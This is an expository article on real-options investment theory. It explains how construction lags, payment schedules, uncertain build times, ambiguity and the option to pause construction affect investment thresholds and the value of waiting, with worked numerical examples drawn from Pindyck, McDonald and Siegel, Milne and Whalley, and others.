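# Time-to-build lags and the value of waiting in real-options models

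## What waiting is worth, and where a building lag enters

In investment economics, real-options theory values the chance to invest as an asset. This asset, called a real option, is the right but not the obligation to make an investment later, and economists price it with the tools they use for financial options. The theory's best-known result is that when the future is uncertain and the money can't be recovered, a decision-maker should often delay a project that already looks profitable.

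The simplest models assume that a project is ready as soon as the investor pays for it. Real projects have a building lag, the time between starting a project and having it in use. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, puts the lag at five to ten years for a new line of aircraft or a new drug. Whether a lag makes waiting more or less attractive matters to anyone deciding when to start a project, including the governments and laboratories now deciding when to build up AI safety capacity, meaning the institutions, trained people, test methods and standards needed to find and reduce dangers from AI systems.

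Waiting has value only if the investment is irreversible, so that the money can't be recovered once spent, and the investor can invest later instead. A steel plant is an irreversible investment because, if demand for steel falls, the owner can sell it only to another steel company, which has little more use for it than the owner does. Pindyck also counts investment in new staff as partly irreversible, because hiring, training and firing all cost money.

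Business schools usually teach the net present value (NPV) rule, which is to invest as soon as discounted expected benefits exceed discounted costs. That rule is correct only when the investment cannot be postponed.

### A factory in two periods

Pindyck's example is a widget factory that costs $800, can be built instantly, and makes one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Since the expected price is always $100, the factory is worth $100 for this year's widget plus $1,000 for all the later ones. The NPV of building now is $300, so under the NPV rule the firm builds.

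Suppose the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. It then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, a gain of $850. That gain has a probability of one half and comes a year from now, so waiting is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now.

The $86 value of waiting is the net of three amounts. The firm gives up $100 of revenue this year and saves about $73 by paying the $800 a year later, for a net loss of $27. But waiting also lets the firm decide not to build if the price falls. The factory would then be worth only $550, so not building avoids a $250 loss. Avoiding that loss, at even odds and a year off, is worth $114.

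The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. When Pindyck lets the firm hedge the widget price on a futures market, the NPV of building today stays at $300, so waiting is still better. The advantage does depend on the construction cost and the probability of a price rise. If the cost is below $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting outweighs the protection against a price fall. At the original cost, it should also build at once if the probability of a price rise is above 88%.

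### The standard model

In a real decision, the uncertainty does not clear up after one year. McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for a project whose value changes continuously in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), a working paper that became a standard journal article in 1986. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would permanently damage the ecology, while a decision to postpone it is easy to reverse. A simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out that asymmetry.

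They assume that the value V of the finished project follows a geometric Brownian motion, which is a random walk in percentage terms:

$$dV = \alpha V\,dt + \sigma V\,dz$$

Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility (how strongly the value fluctuates per year) and dz is random noise. The investor knows the current V but can't be sure of its future values. The investor may pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive a project worth V, and this option has no expiry date.

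The other important quantity is the cost of delay, δ, which is the yearly return, as a share of project value, that an investor loses until the project is finished. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the owner gets the rent as well as any rise in the building's price, while someone who holds an option to buy it gets no rent. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing and nobody would ever invest. If δ is very large, the choice is in effect now or never, and the NPV rule is right again.

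McDonald and Siegel find the best policy by supposing that the investor picks some trigger value C and invests when V first reaches it. The profit at that moment is C − I. It arrives at an unknown date, so the investor has to discount it, and the expected discount factor turns out to be (V/C) raised to a power β. The opportunity is therefore worth

$$F(V) = (C - I)\left(\frac{V}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

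A higher trigger means a bigger profit that comes later and may never come at all. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the trigger at which these effects balance. This is the investment threshold, the current value of the finished project at which it becomes best to start:

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I$$

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

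with r the riskless interest rate. Under the NPV rule the investor would start at V = I, so β/(β − 1) is the hurdle multiple: the investment threshold divided by the value at which the NPV rule would already favour starting. A multiple of 1 means that waiting adds nothing.

Suppose a project costs 6 million and can be built instantly, with an interest rate of 2%, a cost of delay of 6% and volatility of 20%. Then (r − δ)/σ² is −0.04/0.04, or −1, and β is 1.5 plus the square root of 3.25, or about 3.30. The hurdle multiple is 3.30/2.30, or about 1.43, so the threshold is about 8.6 million. At a value of 7 million, the project has an NPV of 1 million, but the right to invest later is worth about 1.32 million, so starting now would give up about 0.32 million. In this example the multiple would be 1 if volatility were zero, so uncertainty accounts for all of the 43% premium over the project's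 cost.

The threshold is quite sensitive to both σ and δ. The formula gives these values for the same 6 million project at 2% interest:

| Volatility (σ) | Cost of delay (δ) | β | Hurdle multiple | Threshold (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9.42 | 1.12 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 6% | 3.30 | 1.43 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 6% | 2.10 | 1.91 | 11.5 |
| 40% | 6% | 1.65 | 2.54 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 3% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 12.0 |
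| 20% | 12% | 6.16 | 1.19 | 7.2 |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because the investor gains from large upward moves and can decline to invest after large downward ones. It also makes the opportunity more valuable, so a company can become worth more while it builds less. Pindyck interprets the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s this way. Oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, and the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while cutting spending on development.

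These parameter values are realistic. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects. By McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb, risk-neutral investors should wait until a project is worth twice its investment cost if its value has no expected growth and a variance σ² equal to the interest rate. At 2% interest, the variance condition implies a volatility of only 14%, less than the 20% they cite for the stock market.

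The effect of changing a parameter depends on what else is held fixed. Pindyck finds that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, while McDonald and Siegel find that it lowers it. Both are right, because Pindyck holds δ fixed, whereas McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate fixed, so δ rises with r. In the 6 million example, a rise in r from 2% to 4% increases the multiple to 1.58 if δ is fixed and reduces it to 1.39 if the growth rate is fixed. The effect of volatility also depends on what is held fixed. If the project's value moves with the wider market, risk-averse investors will demand a higher return from a more volatile project. For any given growth rate, this increases δ and pushes the threshold back down.

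The model also assumes that the investor knows the growth rate. Gierens and Neumann (2025) drop this assumption in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*. The analyst can get the discount rate from markets only if some traded asset moves in step with the project's value, which is usually the case for copper mines but not for public institutions. Pindyck points out that without such an asset, no theory determines the correct rate unless the analyst makes strong assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences.

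### Where a lag enters

Most obviously, a lag delays the payoff. Suppose Pindyck's factory takes a year to build, with the $800 still due at the start. The firm misses this year's $100 whether it invests now or waits, and the NPV of investing now falls from $300 to $200.

A building lag can delay costs as well as the payoff. Builders rarely collect the full price on the first day, and a payment due in five years has a lower present value than the same payment due now. Delayed costs therefore counteract the effect of the delayed payoff, though weakly when interest rates are low.

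A lag also means that news arrives during construction, which can be very valuable to an investor, but only one who can stop building. Suppose the one-year factory costs $200 at the start and $600 on completion. If the firm has to finish, waiting a year is worth $88 more than starting now. If it can abandon the project, it will do so when the price falls, because finishing would mean paying $600 for something worth $550. The option to abandon reduces the advantage of waiting to $66, because it gives a firm that has already begun part of the protection that waiting offers.

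In these examples the firm learns the price over time, whether or not it builds. Other information comes only to firms that start investing. In another of Pindyck's variations, the factory costs $1,200, the firm can build it only this year, and $50 of market research would reveal next year's price in advance. Building without the research has an NPV of −$100. Doing the research and then deciding whether to build is worth $150, so the firm should pay for the research at once. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, propose that this difference helps explain why spending on research and development falls so much less in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings. Uncertainty discourages investment that is costly to reverse, but it can encourage investment that helps resolve the uncertainty.

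Finally, a building lag may leave a firm short of capacity when demand is high. In the standard model, the cost of delay is a constant share of the project's value, and a firm that waits for good news can profit from it immediately. With a lag, a firm that waits for demand to surge must go without the new capacity while it builds. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, find that a lag makes the investment plan much less sensitive to uncertainty in this setting, and that for plausible parameter values uncertainty even brings investment slightly forward.

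### Three questions about a lag

The claim that a lag "reduces the value of waiting" can mean at least three things: that the lag lowers the investment threshold, that it lowers the hurdle multiple, or that it weakens the threshold's response to uncertainty. These effects need not occur together, and much of the apparent disagreement between models comes from treating them as the same.

Whether a longer lag raises or lowers the investment threshold depends largely on when the investor pays. Milne and Whalley (1996), in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, spread the cost evenly over construction. With a cost of delay of 5% and an interest rate of 2%, the threshold for a project that cannot be stopped once begun rises with the lag. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, assumes that both the cost and the payoff come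 at completion. A longer lag then lowers the threshold if the project's value tends to grow, because the investor can expect some growth before paying.

In the widget factory example, a building lag doesn't change the hurdle multiple. With instant building, the firm should build at once only if the factory's value of $1,100 is at least 1.71 times the cost. With a one-year lag and payment at the start, the required ratio rises to 1.89. But the NPV rule now also requires a finished factory to be worth 1.1 times the cost, because the firm loses the first year's revenue. The hurdle multiple, which is the ratio of these two thresholds, is therefore still 1.71.

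Milne and Whalley prove the same thing for the continuous-time model. If construction cannot stop, the multiple is β/(β − 1) for a lag of any length, because an investor who starts is buying a claim on the finished project at a settled price, the problem McDonald and Siegel had already solved. This result depends on the investor being unable to stop. If the investor can halt construction and resume it later, a case Majd and Pindyck modelled in 1987, Milne and Whalley find that the multiple falls as the lag grows.

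When uncertainty rises, the investment threshold rises by the same percentage for a project that cannot be stopped once begun as for one built instantly. In the 6 million example, raising volatility from 20% to 30% lifts the threshold by a third, whether the lag is zero or ten years. An option to pause weakens this response, a result that Milne and Whalley (2000) stress in *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'*, the published version of their comment on Majd and Pindyck.

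An option to abandon can reverse investment's response to uncertainty, as Bar-Ilan and Strange found in 1996. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, reworked their model so that it has an exact solution. With a short lag, uncertainty discourages investment as usual, but with a long enough lag, more uncertainty encourages investment when uncertainty is low and discourages it when uncertainty is high. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

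Delaney's main result is perhaps the clearest case of the threshold and the multiple moving in opposite directions. The investor distrusts the probabilities and plans for the worst growth rate that seems credible. With a discount rate of 20%, expected growth of 10%, volatility of 20% and a cost of 100, a confident investor with no lag has a hurdle multiple of 2.35 and a threshold of 235. If doubt turns the assumed growth of 10% into a decline of 10%, the multiple falls to 1.16, because there is little point in waiting for a value that one expects to shrink. With a ten-year lag, however, the doubtful investor also expects the project to lose most of its value before it is finished, so the threshold rises to about 315.

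## Working out the threshold when a project cannot be stopped

A building lag is simplest to analyse when the investor cannot stop construction once it begins. The investor must then pay the full construction cost and gets the project only when it is finished. Thijssen (2015) gives new airports and railways as examples of projects that cannot be reversed once started and bring no benefits before completion. Builders who are free to stop may also rarely do so. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, cite data on commercial construction in the United States, where developers abandoned about a third of projects during planning but completed over 99% of those that reached construction.

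Milne and Whalley solved this case exactly. They worked backwards, first valuing a project already under construction and then the right to start one.

### From a started project to the threshold

Suppose the project costs I in total and the builder spends it evenly over h years, so that k = I/h goes out each year. An investor who has just started has an obligation to make those payments and a claim on a finished project in h years. The payments are certain, so the investor can discount them at the riskless rate r, which gives a present value of

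$$I_h = \frac{k}{r}\left(1 - e^{-rh}\right)$$

The claim is worth less than a finished project, because its holder misses h years of the return δ. After adjusting for risk, the project's value grows on average at r − δ, so it reaches Ve^((r−δ)h) by completion. Discounting that at r leaves Ve^(−δh). A project that has just started is therefore worth

$$F(V) = Ve^{-\delta h} - I_h$$

F can be negative. If V collapses the day after the start, the investor still owes nearly all of I_h because the project cannot be stopped. A right to halt construction would add another term to F, which would always be positive.

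Under the NPV rule, the investor starts as soon as F reaches zero:

$$V_{NPV} = I_h\, e^{\delta h}$$

Now take the investor who hasn't started. No money is going out and only V is changing, so the right to start obeys the same equation as in McDonald and Siegel's model. Its value is AV^β, where β is the same number as before and A is a constant still to find. (The equation has a second solution, but it becomes infinite as V approaches zero, where the right should be worthless.)

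Two conditions at the threshold V\* settle both A and V\*. The right to start must be worth exactly as much as the started project, because the investor swaps one for the other. The two values must also rise at the same rate with V, since otherwise the investor could do better by starting a little earlier or later. In symbols:

$$A(V^*)^{\beta} = V^*e^{-\delta h} - I_h$$

$$\beta A(V^*)^{\beta-1} = e^{-\delta h}$$

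Multiplying the second equation by V\*/β gives another expression for A(V\*)^β, namely V\*e^(−δh)/β. Setting that equal to the right-hand side of the first equation and solving for V\* gives

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, I_h\, e^{\delta h} = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, V_{NPV}$$

The lag affects V_NPV, but β depends only on r, δ and σ. The hurdle multiple is therefore β/(β − 1) however long construction takes.

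### Six years at 1 million a year

If the earlier 6 million project takes six years to build, at 1 million a year, the payments have a present value of 5.65 million at an interest rate of 2%. With a cost of delay of 6%, each million of current project value is worth e^(−0.36), or about 0.70 million, to an investor who has to wait six years for it. An investor following the NPV rule therefore starts when the project's current value reaches 5.65/0.698, or about 8.10 million. Both rates and the volatility of 20% are unchanged, so β is still 3.30 and the optimal threshold is 1.43 times the NPV threshold, or about 11.62 million.

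If the project is worth 10 million, starting now has an NPV of 1.32 million, but the right to start later is worth 1.49 million. At a project value of 8.10 million, where the NPV is zero, that right is worth about 0.75 million, and an investor who follows the NPV rule and starts then gives up all of it.

The threshold was 8.6 million with instant building, so the six-year lag raises it by 35%. The later payoff alone would raise it by 43%, but spreading the payments lowers the resulting figure by about 6%. If construction takes ten years at 0.6 million a year, the NPV threshold is 9.91 million and the optimal threshold is 14.21 million, again a ratio of 1.43.

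The multiple stays the same because the claim on the finished project, Ve^(−δh), is V multiplied by a constant. It has the same volatility and the same cost of delay as V, so McDonald and Siegel's solution applies to it directly.

The lag makes the opportunity less valuable. At a project value of 7 million, the right to build instantly is worth 1.32 million, while the right to start a six-year build is worth 0.46 million. But the NPV of starting falls further, from 1 million to −0.77 million. It is fairer to compare projects that are equally far above their own NPV thresholds. When each project's value is one sixth above its threshold, waiting gains the investor 0.32 million if building is instant and 0.30 million if it takes six years. The difference comes entirely from the lower present value of the payments.

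In this example, being unable to stop would rarely matter. After two years, 4 million of payments remain, and finishing is worthwhile as long as the project's value is above about 4.9 million. The value would have to fall 58% from the threshold before the investor wanted to stop. After four years, the break-even value is down to 2.2 million. This may partly explain why builders finish nearly everything they begin.

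### What the cost of delay does to a long project

If a project can be built instantly, a higher cost of delay, δ, always lowers the threshold because it makes holding the option more expensive. With a construction lag, a higher δ also reduces the value of the claim the investor gets by starting, which raises the threshold. Milne and Whalley find that the first effect dominates when δ is low and the second when δ is high, which confirms Majd and Pindyck's (1987) intuition.

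For the 6 million project, as δ rises from 3% to 6% to 12%, the threshold for instant building falls from 12.0 to 8.6 to 7.2 million. With six years of construction, the threshold falls from 13.5 to 11.6 million, then rises to 13.9 million. At 12%, the hurdle multiple is only 1.19, so there is little to gain by waiting. The six-year threshold is high at that rate because the project loses about half its present value during construction, and even under the NPV rule the investor would hold off until 11.6 million. Someone who saw only the 13.9 million threshold might easily conclude that uncertainty was the obstacle.

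The constant multiple depends on V moving in percentage terms. Time-to-build models usually assume this, but *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (2000) solves a case in which the underlying variable moves by absolute amounts. In that case, without an option to abandon, the optimal plan doesn't depend on the length of the lag. For example, if the project's value has no trend and the investor pays on completion, the lag discounts the benefit and the cost by the same factor, which cancels out.

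### When the money is due

The derivation used even payments only to calculate I_h. For any other fixed schedule, the investor can replace I_h with the present value of those payments, and the rest of the formula does not change.

Delaney assumes that the whole cost falls due on completion. Her investor is risk-neutral, discounts at a rate ρ and expects the project's value to grow at μ, so the cost of delay is ρ − μ. By completion the project should be worth Ve^(μh), and that is the figure the investor has to compare with the cost. Starting is best once it reaches β/(β − 1) times I, which gives a threshold today of

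$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, I\, e^{-\mu h}$$

In Delaney's example, the confident investor expects 10% growth and has a threshold of about 235 without a lag. A five-year lag multiplies the threshold by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, lowering it to 142. The NPV threshold falls by the same proportion, from 100 to 61, so the hurdle multiple is still 2.35.

The table gives the thresholds for both projects under different payment schedules.

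| When the investor pays | 6 million project, six-year lag: NPV rule | Optimal threshold | Delaney's project, five-year lag: NPV rule | Optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 6.0 | 8.6 | 100 | 235 |
| All at the start | 8.6 | 12.3 | 165 | 387 |
| Evenly during construction | 8.1 | 11.6 | 104 | 245 |
| All on completion | 7.6 | 10.9 | 61 | 142 |

For Delaney's project, a five-year lag raises the threshold by 65% if the investor pays the full cost at the start, but cuts it by 39% if the full cost is due on completion. If the investor splits the cost between the two dates, the lag raises the threshold only when more than about 38% is due at the start. For the 6 million project, the lag raises the threshold on every payment schedule, because the project's risk-adjusted growth is −4% a year and postponing the payments can't make up for that.

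With even payments, lengthening the lag always raises the threshold if δ is more than half the interest rate. Milne and Whalley's example meets that condition, with a δ of 5% and an interest rate of 2%. If the 6 million project instead had a δ of 2% and an interest rate of 6%, a six-year lag would lower its threshold slightly, from 25.8 to 24.4 million.

In *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, Sarkar and Zhang (2013) find that the conventional results, that a longer lag and greater uncertainty both raise the threshold, can fail if the investor can recover enough of the cost or if growth is high enough. In *Investment policy with time-to-build* (2015), which considers companies with debt, they find that the effect of a lag depends on how much the company has borrowed. For a company with the optimal level of debt, the share of the cost due up front is crucial.

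### Mistaking a lower threshold for a lower value of waiting

With the lag, the threshold falls from 235 to 142, so the investor should start at a lower current value. Delaney attributes this fall entirely to the growth that the investor expects during construction, and notes that the lag has no effect on the value of waiting. A common mistake is to conclude from the lower threshold that the lag has reduced that value.

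Suppose the project is currently worth 100. With a five-year lag and payment on completion, it should be worth about 165 when the cost of 100 is due, so starting now has an NPV of about 23.9. The right to start later is worth more, about 26.8, so the investor should wait, even though the project is well above the value at which the NPV rule favours starting.

The mistake of thinking that the lag makes uncertainty less important matters most when conditions change. A rise in volatility from 20% to 30% would lift the threshold from 142 to about 165, the same 16% increase as for a project without a lag. An investor who made this mistake might ignore the rise in volatility.

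The six-year lag raises the threshold of the 6 million project from 8.6 to 11.6 million. An investor facing no uncertainty would also demand more from a project that takes six years to deliver anything, so the increase does not by itself show that the lag strengthens the case for caution under uncertainty.

### When nobody knows how long building will take

So far the lag has been a known number. In *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, Jeon (2024) compares a known lag with an uncertain one of the same average length, for a risk-neutral firm that pays the whole cost at the start. Uncertainty about the lag lowers the investment threshold and raises the value of the opportunity to invest, whatever the lag's probability distribution.

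This result arises because the discount factor falls more slowly as the construction time lengthens. Suppose the investor pays 6 million at the start for a project that will take either three or nine years, with equal odds. With a cost of delay of 6% a year, finishing in three years preserves 83.5% of the project's current value, and finishing in nine preserves 58.3%. The average is 70.9%, compared with 69.8% if the project is certain to take six years. The average is higher because the value gained by finishing three years early exceeds the value lost by finishing three years late, which is discounted over a longer period.

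In this case the threshold falls only slightly, from 12.33 to 12.14 million. The effect is larger with Jeon's own parameters, which include an interest rate of 8%, growth of 2%, volatility of 30% and a cost of 3. Without a lag, the firm should invest when the finished project is worth about 7.7. A lag of exactly ten years raises this threshold to 14.0. If the project instead has a constant chance of completion at every moment and takes ten years on average, the threshold is 12.3. The building time is then very uncertain, with a standard deviation equal to its average.

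Jeon and Nishihara convert an uncertain lag into the certain lag that would lead to the same decision. It is approximately

$$h_c \approx \bar{h} - \frac{\delta v}{2}$$

where h̄ is the average lag and v its variance. For the project that takes three or nine years, the formula gives 6 − 0.06 × 9/2, or 5.73 years. The uncertainty is worth about as much to the investor as finishing three months sooner.

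An uncertain construction lag doesn't change the hurdle multiple either. By waiting, the investor can learn how demand develops, but not how long construction will take, which becomes known only after construction starts. As Jeon and Nishihara explain, the uncertain lag affects the decision only through expected profit. The uncertainty raises that profit somewhat.

This result depends on several conditions, most importantly that the average lag stays the same. When the main uncertainty is whether a project will overrun, it raises the average lag, which usually matters more than the benefit of variation around the average. Work on the Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor in Finland, for example, began in 2005, was due to finish in 2009, and ended in 2022. If the six-year project has an even chance of taking twelve years, the investor should treat it as one that takes about 8.7 years. With payment at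 the start, the threshold then rises from 12.3 to 14.5 million.

A higher variance doesn't reliably mean a larger effect either. Jeon and Nishihara construct a case with a tiny chance of an enormous delay, in which the variance grows without limit while the benefit of uncertainty shrinks to zero. Less extreme versions are realistic, since the data they review usually show a long tail of late projects. They also assume that the lag is independent of demand. Jeon cites work by Alvarez and Keppo in which lags lengthen as demand rises, and this significantly delays investment.

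Uncertainty about the lag can raise the threshold if the cost is due on completion. Suppose Delaney's project takes two or eight years with equal odds, instead of five for certain. The optimal threshold rises from 142 to about 162. An uncertain date increases the present value of both the payoff and the cost, but it increases the cost's more because the investor discounts the cost at 20% a year and the payoff, after allowing for growth, at only 10%. Jeon's result holds for projects with payment at the start, and he reports that it also holds with running costs during construction, but it doesn't extend to every contract.

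### When nobody knows the odds

An investor who doesn't know the lag may still know the probabilities. Under ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, the investor doesn't know the probabilities either. The worst-case growth rate in Delaney's model is μ − σκ, where κ measures the strength of the investor's doubt. If the investor has no doubt, κ is zero and the investor uses μ.

Without a lag, doubt about the growth rate makes this investor start sooner, partly because the payoff arrives immediately and ends the doubt. A building lag removes that advantage because the investor commits today but remains exposed to the unknown growth rate until the project is complete.

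Doubt lowers the hurdle multiple in the formula, but it also changes the factor e^(−μh) to e^((σκ−μ)h), which grows with both the doubt and the lag. The table extends the earlier comparison between the confident investor and the doubtful one, who plans for a decline of 10%. Both investors pay 100 on completion.

| Building lag | Confident: NPV rule | Confident: optimal threshold | Doubtful: NPV rule | Doubtful: optimal threshold |
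|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 235 | 100 | 116 |
| 5 years | 61 | 142 | 165 | 191 |
| 10 years | 37 | 86 | 272 | 315 |

If building is instant, the doubtful investor starts at half the value the confident one requires. With a lag of more than about three and a half years, the doubtful investor requires the higher value. Beyond about seven years, the doubtful investor's threshold also exceeds 235, the standard figure with neither doubt nor delay. Delaney proves that if the doubt is strong enough, the doubtful investor's threshold exceeds the standard figure for a lag of any length.

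The doubtful investor's hurdle multiple stays at 1.16 throughout. With a ten-year lag, this investor holds back because the project looks poor, and would do the same under the NPV rule. Evidence that the decline is less likely than feared would raise the expected payoff directly, so it would help a great deal, while more patience wouldn't help much.

Doubt also changes the effect of volatility. Normally σ does not affect the NPV of starting, but here it enters the assumed growth rate. With κ at 0.5, a rise in volatility from 10% to 20% cuts assumed growth from 5% to zero. If building is instant, the threshold then falls from 144 to 137, whereas higher volatility usually raises it. With a five-year lag, the threshold rises from 112 to 137. The hurdle multiple falls from 1.44 to 1.37 in both cases, so the increase with the lag comes entirely from the lower expected payoff.

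These results apply to a project that pays a single sum on completion. Delaney notes, citing earlier work, that when the payoff is a permanent stream of income, more doubt can delay investment even without a lag, because investing never fully ends the investor's exposure to that doubt.

Ordinary risk aversion can work in a similar way. Delaney (2021), in *A Model of Investment under Uncertainty with Time to Build*, studies a manager who knows what the finished project will pay but not how much it will cost or how long it will take. The manager can suspend work at no cost and can hedge some of the risk in financial markets, but not the risk of technical problems inside the project. Greater risk aversion always delays the start. It had the opposite effect in earlier models with an immediate payoff, because investors could escape the risk by investing. Here, the manager remains exposed to the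 technical risks until the project is finished.

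## When construction can be paused

An aircraft maker developing a new model pays for engineering, then prototypes, then testing and tooling, and it can stop work between any two of these stages. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, put the whole sequence at eight to ten years. In their model, published in a journal in 1987, the investor can pause, and the hurdle multiple therefore varies with the lag. The 1987 results didn't show this variation because the calculation left out the value of pausing.

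### A project built in instalments

The value V of the finished project follows the same random walk as before. The investor can spend at most k a year, so if k is 1 million, a project that costs 6 million takes at least six years. The investor can also stop spending for as long as they like. Stopping and restarting are free, and the half-built project doesn't deteriorate. The project earns nothing until it is complete, and an investor who gives up recovers nothing.

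The decision now depends on two state variables, V and K. V changes whether or not anyone is building, while K, the remaining cost of finishing the project, falls only when the investor spends. Each outlay buys the right to make the next one, and the last buys the finished project. This makes the investment a compound option, which is an option on an option.

The best spending rule is all or nothing. A dollar of progress costs a dollar however fast the work goes, so if the next dollar adds more than a dollar to the value of the project, the investor should spend at the full rate k, and otherwise should spend nothing. The whole plan therefore comes down to one threshold V\* for each K. (The rule depends on indifference to risk. The risk-averse manager in Delaney's 2021 model varies the rate of spending with the expected cost still to come.)

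While work is going on, the value F of the project satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2V^2F_{VV} + (r-\delta)VF_V - rF - kF_K - k = 0$$

where subscripts stand for derivatives. The first three terms appear in the equation for any option on V. The term −kF_K is the value that a year's progress adds, and the final k is the money spent on it. During a pause the last two terms drop out and the solution is AV^β, as it was for the right to start in the previous section, except that A now depends on K.

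Majd and Pindyck's base case is the 6 million project with a six-year lag. They worked backwards from completion on a grid of project values and found that the investor should start when the project's value reaches 11.02 million. The threshold for continuing construction was 9.49 million with 5 million still to spend, and 1.82 million with 1 million still to spend.

The threshold for starting was about double the present value of the outlays, which was 5.65 million. Majd and Pindyck concluded that a simple NPV rule could lead to gross over-investment, and that time to build makes uncertainty depress investment more.

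The factor of two is too high for their own example, because it compares the value of a finished project today with the cost of one that arrives in six years. They also report a threshold of 7.69 million after subtracting the return lost during construction. Dividing that by 5.65 million gives a hurdle multiple of 1.36. The exact multiple for a project that cannot be stopped is 1.43, so their investor seems to gain very little from being able to pause.

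### The missing condition

Milne and Whalley found that Majd and Pindyck had imposed five conditions on a problem that needs six. The unknowns are the project's value while work is going on, its value during a pause, and the threshold between working and pausing. Three of the five conditions are that a finished project is worth V, that a project with no prospects is worth nothing, and that the right to pause hardly matters when V is very high. The other two are that, at the threshold, the project's value in progress equals its value on hold, and that the two values change at the same rate with V.

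All five conditions also hold for a project that cannot be stopped, so they can't identify the solution for one that can. Milne and Whalley's sixth condition is

$$F_K(V^*,K) = -1$$

At the threshold, one more dollar of spending raises the value of the project by exactly one dollar. If it raised the value by more, the investor should already have been spending at a lower V, and if by less, the investor should still be waiting.

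Majd and Pindyck's printed values fail this test. At a V of 11.02 million, their project is worth 2.02 million with 6 million left to spend and 3.34 million with 5 million left. Spending the first million therefore adds about 1.32 million to the project's value, so an investor who can pause should have started sooner.

The error came from borrowing a standard procedure for American put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price at any time. The holder exercises a put once, for a payoff known in advance. In a project with pauses, the value of continuing depends on when the investor will later stop, so the value and the threshold have to be found together. Majd and Pindyck first calculated the value of a project in progress for every V and then looked for the threshold, which amounts to assuming that work never stops.

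Their thresholds should therefore match the formula for a project that cannot be stopped, and they do, roughly:

| Outlay remaining (million) | Majd and Pindyck's threshold | Formula without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.02 | 11.62 |
| 5 | 9.49 | 9.21 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 7.01 |
| 3 | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.51 |

Much of the difference comes from the grid. Its neighbouring project values are about 16% apart, so the next candidate after 11.02 million was 12.81 million.

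Two further checks need only arithmetic. First, when V is 42.52 million, Majd and Pindyck value the project at 23.70 million, but a project that cannot be stopped is worth 24.01 million at that point, and the right to stop can't make a project worth less. Second, the ability to pause can only lower the threshold. With volatility of 40% and a cost of delay of 2%, the threshold is 37.2 million without pausing, but Majd and Pindyck print 121.51 million for the threshold with pausing.

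### How far pausing lowers the threshold

Let C be the value of the right to pause, as it stands when construction begins. A project that has just started is then worth Ve^(−δh) − I_h + C, where I_h is the present value of the outlays, as before. The two conditions that settled the threshold in the previous section now give

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,e^{\delta h}\left(I_h - C + \frac{V^*C_V}{\beta}\right)$$

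C is positive. It shrinks as V rises, because the owner of a very valuable project seldom wants to stop, so C_V is negative. Both new terms reduce the bracket, so the threshold is lower than it would be without the right to pause.

No formula exists for C, so Milne and Whalley calculated the threshold numerically, dividing the outlay into as many as five blocks and extrapolating to continuous spending. For the 6 million project, their method gives a threshold of about 10.4 million. The NPV threshold is still 8.1 million, so the option to pause cuts the hurdle multiple from 1.43 to about 1.29.

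The effect is much larger in riskier projects. Milne and Whalley give results for a cost of delay of 12%, an interest rate of 4% and volatility of 50%. If construction cannot stop, the multiple is 2.23 for any lag. If it can pause, the threshold is about 60% above the NPV threshold for a three-year build, and less than 10% above it for a twelve-year build. For a project that costs 6 million in total, these are the thresholds in millions:

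| Construction time | NPV rule | Optimal, no stopping | Optimal, free pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8.1 | 18.0 | about 13 |
| 12 years | 20.1 | 44.8 | under 22.1 |

The multiple falls as the lag lengthens because a longer project commits the investor to less money each year. Built over twelve years, the 6 million project takes half a million a year. If the investor starts and prospects collapse a year later, the investor has lost half a million and can keep the partly built project in case prospects recover. Waiting that year would avoid the loss but delay completion by a year if prospects hold up. With three-year construction, the first year takes 2 million, so the investor has more reason to wait.

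The high cost of delay matters for a different reason, which is that it makes the multiple modest to begin with. Milne and Whalley find that pausing lowers the threshold by about the same percentage whatever δ is, so when δ is high, a long lag can remove nearly all of the multiple. When δ is low, waiting loses little, so the multiple starts high and much of it can remain. Milne and Whalley therefore recommend the NPV rule only for projects with both a long construction time and a high cost of delay. For most parameter values, they say, the investor still has to take both options into account.

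As Milne and Whalley stress, pausing also weakens the threshold's response to volatility. If volatility rises from 20% to 50% in the example above, the NPV threshold doesn't change. The optimal threshold for a project that cannot stop rises by 81%, as the multiple goes from 1.23 to 2.23. For the twelve-year project with free pausing, it rises by less than 10%, because the multiple is never below 1 in their calculations and ends below 1.1. Majd and Pindyck had concluded the opposite, that time to build magnifies the effect of uncertainty.

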